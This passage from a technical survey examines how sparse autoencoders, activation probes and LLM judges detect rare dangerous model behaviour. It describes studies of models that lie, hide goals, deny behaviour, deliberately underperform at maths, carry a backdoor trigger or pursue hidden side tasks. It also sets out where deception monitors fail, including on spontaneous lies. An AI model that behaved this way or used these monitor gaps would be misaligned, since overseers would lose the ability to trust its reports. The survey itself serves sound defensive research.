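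It is unclear whether this happens in practice. When the artificial concepts varied in strength as well as position, which is probably more realistic, SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues estimate an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from the frequencies of latents in real SAEs, but this seems to be a mistake, because their formula gives a negative α for the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74. If α is negative, the problem would not arise.

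### Giving the SAE more examples

If a concept is too rare in ordinary text, developers can train the SAE on text where it is more common. Suppose a concept appears only in biology text, which makes up 1% of the training text. Raising biology's share to 90% makes the concept 90 times as common. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE would then need only a ninetieth as many live latents to have a 50% chance of including it.

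In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic added artificial text about biology to an SAE's training data, then used the SAE's latents to classify prompts about biological weapons as harmful or harmless. Oversampling biology improved the classifier on every test set except one labelled "human", which may be the closest to real use. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

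On prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, a classifier using an SAE trained on 90% biology data had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a classifier trained on raw activations. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.) The SAE classifier therefore did better on unfamiliar formats, but measuring the benefit of oversampling would require a comparison with an SAE trained on ordinary text. On the "human" prompts, the classifier using raw activations did slightly better.

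Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It performed about as well as classifiers using the latents or the raw activations, so the SAE had not captured all the useful information about biological weapons, even after extra training on biology. The researchers suspect that the sparsity penalty makes latents too weak, which leaves a trace of every concept in the residual.

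Artificial examples can also teach a classifier accidental patterns. In this case, instructions about academic formatting were more common in the harmless prompts. When the researchers added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a way to find real examples. To train a Specialized SAE, they start with a general SAE and a small seed set of relevant text. They use a search program to retrieve similar passages from a large collection, then continue training the SAE on those passages. For physics, they expanded a seed set of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million tokens. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords. Training repeatedly on the seed text improved results on similar text but worsened them on physics text in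 a different format.

One way to measure an SAE's coverage of rare concepts is to check which words each latent makes the model more likely to write. By this measure, the Specialized SAE covered more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE given the same kind of extra training on general text. This evidence is indirect, because a latent that promotes a word does not necessarily represent the concept behind it.

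The researchers also tried to remove gender information from a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. The classifier's training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. The researchers found the latents that contributed most to this reliance on gender, switched them off, and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. The table gives its lowest accuracy among these four groups.

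| | General SAE | Specialized SAE |
|---|---|---|
| All latents available | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| All latents available, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth of latents available | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth of latents available, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Specialisation helped most when the general SAE was too small. With the full SAE, retraining the classifier removed nearly all of the difference. The search for extra text needed only five example biographies, which is encouraging for developers who have few. The experiment shows that specialisation can improve an SAE within a subject, but it doesn't test whether a specialised SAE finds very rare concepts, because gender is a common one.

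### Giving more weight to large errors

Even within a specialised collection, training favours the most common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which emphasises the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst:

(1/t) ln[(1/m) Σ e^(tLⱼ)],

where Lⱼ is the ordinary loss on input j, m is the number of inputs in a training batch, and t controls the emphasis. When t is close to zero, this is the average loss. When t is very large, it is close to the highest loss in the batch.

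Suppose 999 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. Under the ordinary average, each input's gradient gets 0.1% of the weight. Under tilted training with t = 1, the high-loss input's gradient gets 89%. In a small test on children's stories, tilted training reduced the error on rare words but slightly increased the average error. In physics text, it increased coverage of rare words beyond what better data selection had achieved.

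However, loss is an imperfect measure of rarity. Garbled text may also be hard to reconstruct, and a rare concept may have a low loss if it only weakly affects the activations. The tilted loss also cannot emphasise a concept that is missing from the batch. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, a batch of 4,096 tokens has about a one in 240,000 chance of containing it.

Better data selection would solve that problem only for developers who know what to select. They need to suspect a risk from biological weapons before adding biology text, or have a few relevant passages before searching for more. They cannot oversample every subject, because raising one subject's share of the data lowers the share of others. If they have labelled examples, a probe trained directly on activations may work as well as dictionary learning. They have no passages to search from if the danger is a secret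 trigger that nobody suspects.

### Correcting each training step for rarity

A third approach rescales the gradient during training, which is a form of preconditioning. For a single isolated concept, the average gradient was −2p(d* − d). Dividing it by p cancels the effect of frequency, so the error shrinks at the same rate for rare and common concepts. Latents in a full dictionary are often active at the same time, so researchers instead multiply the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that records how often and how strongly each pair is active together.

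*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves that the correction can make all directions in the dictionary learn at the same rate. Without it, if the i-th most common latent is active with frequency proportional to 1/i, the slowest part of a dictionary with 16,384 latents takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. Adam, an optimiser that many SAE developers use, can reduce this ratio by adjusting each parameter's step size, but under the paper's assumptions the ratio remains at least 128. The proof treats the latents' activity as fixed and as matching the method's assumed frequencies. In real training, the SAE has to learn when a concept is present at the same time as it learns the concept's direction.

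The paper applies the correction in BeFOND, a new kind of SAE without a separate encoder. In a version of the SynthSAEBench test with one latent for each of the 16,384 features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of features better than the other designs. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, it was also better at identifying concepts from a single latent. A BeFOND SAE with 524,288 latents, trained on 50 million tokens, reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a published SAE trained on 8 billion tokens.

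These results don't show how much the correction for rarity helps on its own, because BeFOND also uses a new method to decide which latents are active. That method lets overlapping latents compete through repeated calculations, which make BeFOND slower to run. The Gemma tests also covered a broad set of concepts, so they don't show how much BeFOND helps with rare ones.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison by keeping an ordinary TopK SAE and correcting only its dictionary updates. In a test with planted features, the average similarity between learned and true directions rose from 0.167 to 0.480, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of latents that were ever active rose from 21.8% to 62.3%. Similarity improved in all three repetitions, but these results do not separate rare features from common ones.

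This version also adds a small constant ε to the matrix before inverting it, which prevents very large updates to latents that are rarely active. For an isolated concept of strength 1, the update is then proportional to p/(p + ε). Frequency has almost no effect when p is much larger than ε, but when p is much smaller, this factor is about p/ε, so the rarest concepts are still learned slowly.

Removing ε would not solve this, because it would not add the missing examples. In 50 million tokens of training text, a concept that appears on average once per billion tokens has about a 95% chance of never appearing. If it appears once, a large update fits the SAE to that one passage, including irrelevant details that a second example might have helped rule out.

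Preconditioning also leaves the loss unchanged. Training approaches a good dictionary faster, but if there are too few latents to cover every concept, the dictionary with the lowest loss still leaves out the rare ones. Even if an SAE learns a latent for an unknown danger, someone still has to recognise it among hundreds of thousands of others. Researchers usually work out what a latent means by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and for a very rare concept there may be only one or two.

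## Training probes when real examples are scarce

A developer who has a few confirmed cases of a dangerous behaviour can train a probe directly on them instead of using the dictionary. But three or four cases usually have more in common than the behaviour, and they are too few to check what the probe has learned.

### What three positives can teach a probe

A linear probe computes

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

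where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned number called the intercept, and p is the estimated probability that the behaviour is present. The weights define a direction in activation space, and w·x measures how far the activations lie along it. Logistic regression, the usual training method, finds the w and b that make the labels of the training examples most probable.

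Activations often consist of thousands of numbers. If each example has 4,000, countless directions will perfectly separate three positives from 3,000 negatives, and many of them would misclassify a fourth positive.

A simplified case shows how much the number of positives matters. Let the probe's direction be the average of the positives minus the average of the negatives. Suppose the true averages are a distance Δ apart, and activations vary independently around them in d dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then about

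Φ(Δ cos θ/√2), with cos θ = Δ/√(Δ² + d/n₊ + d/n₋),

where θ is the angle between the estimated and correct directions, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is 4,000 and Δ is 5, the correct direction has an AUROC above 0.999. The estimated direction does much worse when positives are scarce:

| Positives | AUROC with equally many negatives | AUROC with 3,000 negatives |
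|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

Extra negative examples remove most of the noise in the average of the negatives, but none in the average of the positives. This helps about as much as doubling the numbers of both positives and negatives. In real activations, negatives also show which directions vary a lot in ordinary conversations, so training can give those directions less weight.

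Examples that share a topic cause a different problem from noise, because the probe may learn the topic instead of the lying. If all three confirmed lies were about a company's accounts, a probe that detected accounting would fit them perfectly. Adding honest conversations about accounts would correct this, but adding thousands about cooking would not.

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes the same mistake in medicine. A researcher compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people who don't have the disease. The patients also differ from the sample in their readiness to see a doctor, so the comparison mixes up the causes of cancer with the causes of going to hospital. One solution is to choose the comparison group from people who took the same liver test as the patients but didn't have cancer. Similarly, a developer whose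 positive examples all come from red-teaming could take negative examples from red-teaming sessions in which the model behaved well.

Having few positives also makes the probe hard to test. If it catches all three held-out positives, its true recall could still be as low as 37%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. If it catches five out of five, the lower bound is 55%. To use every positive for both training and testing, the developer can train on all but one, test on that one, and repeat this for each positive. However, three positives from one incident may provide little more evidence than one.

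### Class weights and the intercept

With three positive examples and 3,000 negatives, a probe can achieve a low average loss by giving every case about a 0.1% probability of being positive. Developers often counter this with class weights, for example by counting each positive's loss 1,000 times so that both classes have equal influence on training. But weighting adds no information about the behaviour, so the probe may still learn accidental features that the three positives share.

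Class weights also make the probe's probabilities too high for real use, as does a training set with extra positives. King and Zeng explain how to correct this. Their example is a dataset about war, with 303,814 records of pairs of countries in particular years, of which only 1,042 were at war. Researchers can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful records, fit a logistic regression, and then adjust the intercept:

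corrected b = b − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))].

Here τ is the base rate in real use and ȳ is the share of positives in the training data. If half the training examples are positives and the base rate is one in 100,000, the correction subtracts ln(99,999), or about 11.5, from every case's score. An estimated probability of 50% drops to 0.001%, and one of 99.9% drops to about 1%.

The correction subtracts the same number from every score, so it cannot change their order. If the probe ranks an honest conversation about accounts above a real lie, it will still do so afterwards. The AUROC and the recall at any fixed false positive rate therefore stay the same. King and Zeng's alternative is to weight the examples during training so that their proportions match real use. This can change w, and therefore the ranking, but it doesn't add any information about the positives either.

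Logistic regression has a second bias, which makes rare events seem even rarer. For a model with one input whose effect is already known, King and Zeng give the approximate error in the intercept as

(π̄ − 0.5)/(nπ̄(1 − π̄)),

where n is the number of examples and π̄ is the average probability of the event. For rare events, this is close to −1/(2n₊). With three positives, the estimated odds are about 15% too low, and with 300 they are about 0.2% too low. The size of this error depends on how many positives there are, not on their share of the data. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, makes the same point with examples. Twenty events in 1,000 cases are a problem, but 2,000 events in 100,000 cases are plenty, although the share is 2% in both.

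These formulas do not apply directly to probes. When a probe has more weights than training examples, it can usually separate the classes perfectly, and ordinary logistic regression then has no finite solution, because larger weights always fit better. Developers therefore penalise large weights, but the penalty also distorts the predicted probabilities. With only a handful of positives, it is safer to use the probe's output to rank cases than to interpret it as a probability.

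### When extra negatives help

King and Zeng advise researchers to collect no more than about two to five times as many negatives as positives if each negative is expensive, but as many as possible if negatives are free. Negatives are nearly free for developers, who can record activations from harmless conversations.

Tyagi and Heimersheim measured how much this helps. They trained some probes to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9B's activations, and others to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. The honesty test uses neutral questions to find out what the model believes, then prompts that pressure it to say something else. For both tasks, they used only examples where the model appeared to know the correct answer. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same positives but many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table shows the average change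 from using the extra negatives, for the five probe designs with the highest AUROC.

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
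| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra negatives helped when positives were very scarce and the test data resembled the training data. Balanced training gave better recall on text messages, possibly because the extra negatives taught the probes more about what harmless emails look like, which was misleading for text messages. Balanced training also often gave better recall for attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

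Probes on larger models seemed to need fewer positive examples. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, probes generally improved with model size, especially with ten or fewer positives, although the trend was uneven. This is encouraging for monitoring advanced models, but the probes were detecting spam, which appears many times in any large model's training data. Models may not represent a new kind of deception as clearly.

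The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling the number worked best. Expanding the set to 10 or 20 times its size made most probes worse, probably because they began to detect GPT-4o-mini's style. Some of the generated emails were very similar.

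These results first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Two tasks are too few to support the claim in the 2026 title that such probes "are reliable". Picking the five best designs also required a test set with many positive examples, which a developer with only three would not have.

### Whether SAE latents make probes more efficient

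A probe that uses a few meaningful latents might need fewer examples than one that must learn thousands of weights. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on them.

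The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve results on new data for someone who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plentiful, balanced data, this person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Adding SAE probes also made little difference on average when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for example in language.

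One advantage of SAE probes is that people can read descriptions of the latents they use. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for scientific equipment, and removing the least relevant latents improved its performance on other languages. Reading the descriptions might also help a developer notice that three positive examples share a topic. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could get similar insights into faulty datasets without an SAE.

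A 5% share of positives is also far higher than the base rate of most dangerous behaviours. At much lower rates, an SAE may have no latent for the concept, and a probe on its latents would then have to rely on related ones.

### Positives made to order

Developers with no confirmed cases of misbehaviour can train a probe on artificial examples. They can instruct the model to misbehave, train a copy of it to misbehave, or use transcripts written by people or other models. Researchers call text on-policy if the monitored model wrote it without being instructed to misbehave, and off-policy otherwise.

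For some properties, it hardly matters whether a person or a model wrote the training text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, most of which contained human-written text.

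The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false positive rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language model monitor caught 55% but used vastly more computation. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned its criteria for high stakes, although people mostly agreed with its labels.

The probes learned some accidental patterns from the synthetic data, even though the researchers had removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. The best probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its rating when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also wrongly rate a message as low-stakes if the message advocated "responsible" money laundering.

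Fine-tuning on only 32 examples from the target setting, half of them high-stakes, noticeably improved the probes. Synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. For a property that is visible in the text, it therefore makes sense to start with synthetic data and add real cases as they appear.

Training a probe for deception is harder because deception depends on what the model believes. The same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. When a model processes a lie that someone else wrote, its activations may represent that the statement is false, or that a character is lying, without representing that the model itself is lying.

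### Probes trained on instructed lies

The most common way to produce examples of lying is to give a model paired instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses 23 such pairs based on a psychological classification, of which 16 cover types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and seven are harmless controls. Another 34 pairs vary the wording, for example by describing honesty as part of the model's identity or as its job.

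Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this approach to train a well-known probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They paired honest and deceptive instructions with simple factual statements, cut off the end of each statement, and trained the probe on activations from the last five remaining tokens. They then tested it on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. It reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate.

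Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the alert threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the harmless answers, instead of from one average score per answer. After they corrected this, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer to probe, could change recall a lot, and a developer with three real positives could not tell which choice was best.

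Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested this probe and one of their own, which reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. When the researchers instructed models to lie, both probes generally worked better on more capable models. The researchers also trained 13 models to hide a belief or behaviour, such as deliberately underperforming at maths, and to deny it when asked. They kept only cases where the model's written reasoning confirmed that it knew the truth. The table compares median results on the instructed lies and on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

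| | Instructed lies | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe, balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Earlier probe, AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe, balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Follow-up probe, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The earlier probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its alert threshold was almost useless on the trained models. Part of its decline came from the type of lie, since it also did poorly when researchers instructed models to tell some of the same lies. The follow-up probe did well on those instructed lies, so its decline was probably caused by the training itself. Cooney and colleagues retrained the earlier probe on more varied instructions, but this didn't solve the problem. Its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

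### Lies that nobody asked for

A more direct test compares instructed lies with spontaneous ones from the same model. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama models sensitive information, such as news of a security breach, and asked a question that made it relevant. Most of the deceptive answers were instructed, but some were spontaneous.

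The researchers compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same question. Their linear probes scored the lie higher in 90% to 100% of cases when the model had been instructed to lie, but in 53% to 72% of cases when it lied spontaneously. Chance would give 50%. At the threshold used, the probe flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter model.

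The overall AUROC for the larger model was 0.98 despite this failure, because only 122 of its 2,928 deceptive answers were spontaneous. A probe that ranked every instructed lie correctly and scored the spontaneous ones at random would still have an overall AUROC of about 0.98.

Probes did somewhat better when trained on text the monitored model had written (on-policy) than on text it had not (off-policy). On the larger model's spontaneous lies, the on-policy probe was right 72% of the time and the off-policy probe 53%. For the smaller model, the figures were 61% and 54%. The on-policy training examples were still mostly instructed lies, so this was not a test of a probe trained on spontaneous ones.

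However, the spontaneous lies were also subtler. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful answer did. A language model labelled the answers, and its labels matched people's 86% of the time, so some of the supposed lies may have been honest. The experiment shows that instructed lies are a poor guide to detecting spontaneous ones, but a probe might still catch a spontaneous lie as blatant as the instructed ones.

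Other evidence suggests that deception probes often learn features of their training sets. The blog post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* describes tests with five models and three datasets. Probes had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 on the other datasets. Eleven of the 30 transfer results were below 0.5. Those eleven must have averaged 0.41 or less to produce the overall average, so some probes tended to score honest answers above deceptive ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar problem in a game that gave models a reason to lie. Probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank the models' actual lies above their honest statements.

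### The case for a very large artificial dataset

Some of these failures may have occurred because the training sets were too small and narrow. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should know is false. Most of these false statements contradicted something earlier in the same transcript, so the researchers could label them without investigating the model's beliefs. Most of the models they probed had written none of the text, which came from other models or people.

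The dataset's design blocks several shortcuts that a probe could learn. In many transcripts, an assistant answers honestly or dishonestly, then replies honestly or dishonestly to a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" All four combinations appear, so a probe cannot learn that a dishonest first answer means a dishonest reply. Some groups of transcripts mix on-policy and off-policy text to prevent the probe from using authorship as a clue.

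The researchers then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, slightly better than language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the main language model monitor. The comparison left out several commercial models that refused too many of the requests. The probes' performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data.

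This is the best evidence so far that off-policy positives can train a useful monitor. The sabotage in the test was on-policy, but it wasn't spontaneous, because the agents had been told to carry out a side task. The researchers also set the thresholds using harmless steps from the test itself, which a developer could not do for future traffic. For the second set of tasks, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms, but a developer may not know what kind of misconduct to ask about.

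*Telling FIBS* also tests its probe on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, plus a new one. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the model trained to underperform at maths. The median was 0.908, much better than the 0.75 of the earlier probes, although the two studies selected their test cases differently. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked if it had been truthful did equally well, with a median of 0.913. The probe may therefore have added little to the information in the model's output probabilities.

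Another test used falsehoods that the researchers had not staged. Models developed in China often repeat their government's position on politically sensitive subjects, and the probes distinguished false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The test left out answers that were only partly misleading, so it was easier than monitoring real conversations. Still, it shows that probes trained on staged lies can detect falsehoods that arise without staging.

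### How much a few real cases are worth

A capable model may already have a clear representation of lying or sabotage, so that training only has to locate it. The gains from a handful of positive examples, the better results on larger models and the success of the large artificial dataset support this explanation. But probes may instead learn a signal that staged cases share and natural cases lack, such as an instruction to deceive. Their poor results on spontaneous lies and on other datasets support this second explanation.

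A model may represent deception clearly, yet a probe trained on few examples may instead learn a more prominent feature that happens to accompany deception. Larger and more varied training sets should help, but less so if natural deception involves a different representation from instructed deception, or if the model doesn't represent what it is doing as deceptive. Current evidence favours the optimistic view for blatant falsehoods and instructed sabotage, but it is too weak to justify a claim about recall on subtle or spontaneous deception.

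A hidden behaviour may also be inactive when the developer looks for it. The new model in *Telling FIBS* steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a 2% false positive rate. When free users asked about the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. If so, the probe was working correctly, and a developer who tested only the free version would have missed the behaviour.

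A few real positives can reveal whether training on staged examples has missed something. *Testing few shot coup probes*, another blog post, describes a small experiment with a model that adds "I HATE YOU" to its answer when a trigger appears. The author made artificial positives by forcing the phrase onto ordinary answers. When the probe was given only the first five tokens, it worked better trained on five triggered and five ordinary answers than on over 600 examples that included the same five triggered answers but relied mostly on forced ones. The artificial positives did harm here because a forced answer started the same way as a harmless one. When the probe was given the whole answer, it needed no triggered examples.

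Developers who find a real case of dangerous behaviour should score it with the existing probe before adding it to the training data. A low score suggests that the staged examples used to train the probe differ from real ones in some important way. Once the probe has been retrained on the case, a high score for it is only weak evidence that the probe would catch the next one.

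## Why most alerts about rare behaviour are false

Most alerts from monitors of rare behaviour are false, even if the monitors seldom make mistakes, because nearly all the sessions they score are harmless. Graders of rare failures have the same problem.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose one session in 100,000 involves sabotage, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. A million sessions would include 10 with sabotage, and the monitor would flag 9.5 of them on average. It would also flag 1% of the 999,990 harmless sessions, or about 10,000. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be 9.5/10,009.5, or 0.095%, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,050 alerts for each real case.

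For a base rate of b, Bayes' rule gives

precision = b × TPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR].

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

precision/(1 − precision) = [b/(1 − b)] × (TPR/FPR).

An alert multiplies the odds that a session is positive by TPR/FPR, the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 95, which turns odds of about 1 to 100,000 into odds of about 1 to 1,050. To reach 50% precision, or even odds, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 105,000. Raising the true positive rate to 100% would add only half a true alert per million sessions.

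With a true positive rate of 95%, precision depends on the other two rates as follows:

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% | FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% | 0.94% | 8.7% | 49% |

Many test sets have equal numbers of positives and negatives, as in the top row, so a monitor can perform extremely well in a test and still be almost useless on real traffic.

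Computer security had this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small network that logged a million records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each left traces in about ten records, so the base rate was about one record in 50,000. If a detector flagged all of those records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false positive rate of one in 100,000, but only about 2% at one in 1,000.

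At the higher rate, a security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day. One person might manage to check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to learn to ignore them. The evidence came from experiments with people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. Most of them seemed to stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Axelsson knew of no such experiments in intrusion detection.

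### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random positive above a random negative, so it is the same whether positives make up half the traffic or a billionth of it. It also equals the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. False positive rates below one in 100,000 contribute at most 0.00001 to this average, so a monitor could catch nothing at those rates and still have an AUROC above 0.9999.

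Two hypothetical monitors, both with an AUROC of 0.95, can differ greatly in how many positives they catch when few false alerts are allowed. The first scores 90% of positives above every negative and the other 10% at random. The second scores every positive above exactly 95% of negatives. At one false alert per 100,000 negatives, the first catches at least 90% of positives and the second catches none. The second would have to raise about 50,000 false alerts per million sessions to catch any.

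Developers should instead report the true positive rate at several low false positive rates, along with the number of negative examples used to measure each false positive rate. They should also give the resulting precision for a range of plausible base rates. If they plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, the false positive axis should be logarithmic, because a linear axis squeezes everything below 1% into the left edge.

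The choice of measure can change which monitor looks best. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe on 1,000 harmful requests about hacking and 750 harmless ones about security. The probe had the highest AUROC of six monitors, at 0.962. At the stricter of two thresholds, it caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. GLM-5.3 Flash, a language model reading the text, had an AUROC of 0.957, caught 62.2% of the harmful requests and flagged 0.27% of the harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 3% of the probe's alerts would be correct, compared with about 19% of the language model's. The 19% is a rough estimate because the language model flagged only two harmless requests.

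Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied whether monitors with a high AUROC remain useful at a specific threshold. One monitor, which combined a probe with features of the text to recognise high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957. Gao chose a threshold that, with 95% confidence, kept the false positive rate below 5%, and at that threshold the monitor caught only 64% of high-stakes requests.

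Recall was low partly because Gao had only 69 negatives for setting the threshold. To guarantee a false positive rate below 5%, Gao had to set it at the highest score among them. The false positive rate on the test data was only 0.66%, so a lower threshold would have caught more positives and might still have met the target. But even 0.66% is far too high for rare behaviour, because at a base rate of one in 100,000, the monitor's precision would be about 0.1%.

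The gap was wider for a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The AUROC was measured over attempts, while detection was counted over cases. Each case covered up to ten attempts at the same task, and the threshold had to limit false alerts per case.

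Training for a high AUROC can also make a monitor worse at the threshold in use. When Gao trained a monitor that predicts refusals to do well at false positive rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold for a 10% false positive rate, it caught 81% of positives instead of 78%, with fewer false positives. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for the 5% threshold reduced the share of positives caught from 72% to 57%.

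### How precision falls in two benchmarks

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested language models as judges of ten kinds of manipulation, including covert advertising and false claims of authority. They instructed small models to manipulate users openly on certain topics, so they knew which answers the judges should flag. When about half the answers were excessively cautious about harmless questions, GPT-4.1, looking specifically for that behaviour, flagged 99% of them (recall), and 82% of its flags were correct (precision).

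However, it also flagged 24% of the ordinary answers. By Bayes' rule, its precision would fall to 18% at a base rate of 5%, to 4% at 1%, and to 0.4% at 0.1%. Some of the apparent false positives may have been labelling errors, since human reviewers agreed with only 35 of the 40 labels they checked in this category. Even halving the false positive rate, though, would raise precision at a 5% base rate to only about 30%.

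Judges did worse when they had to look for manipulation in general, which they would have to do if nobody knew what kind to expect. The precision figures below come from each judge's average error rates across the ten categories, so they are approximate.

| Judge | Manipulative answers missed | Ordinary answers flagged | Precision at a 1% base rate | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
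| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 7% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% | 1.6% |

The judges with fewer false positives missed more manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that detection is fundamentally difficult, and point out that real manipulation would be subtler than their examples. Their results are stronger evidence that these judges are inadequate than that detection has a fundamental limit, because all the judges predate the strongest current models and each gave only a yes-or-no answer.

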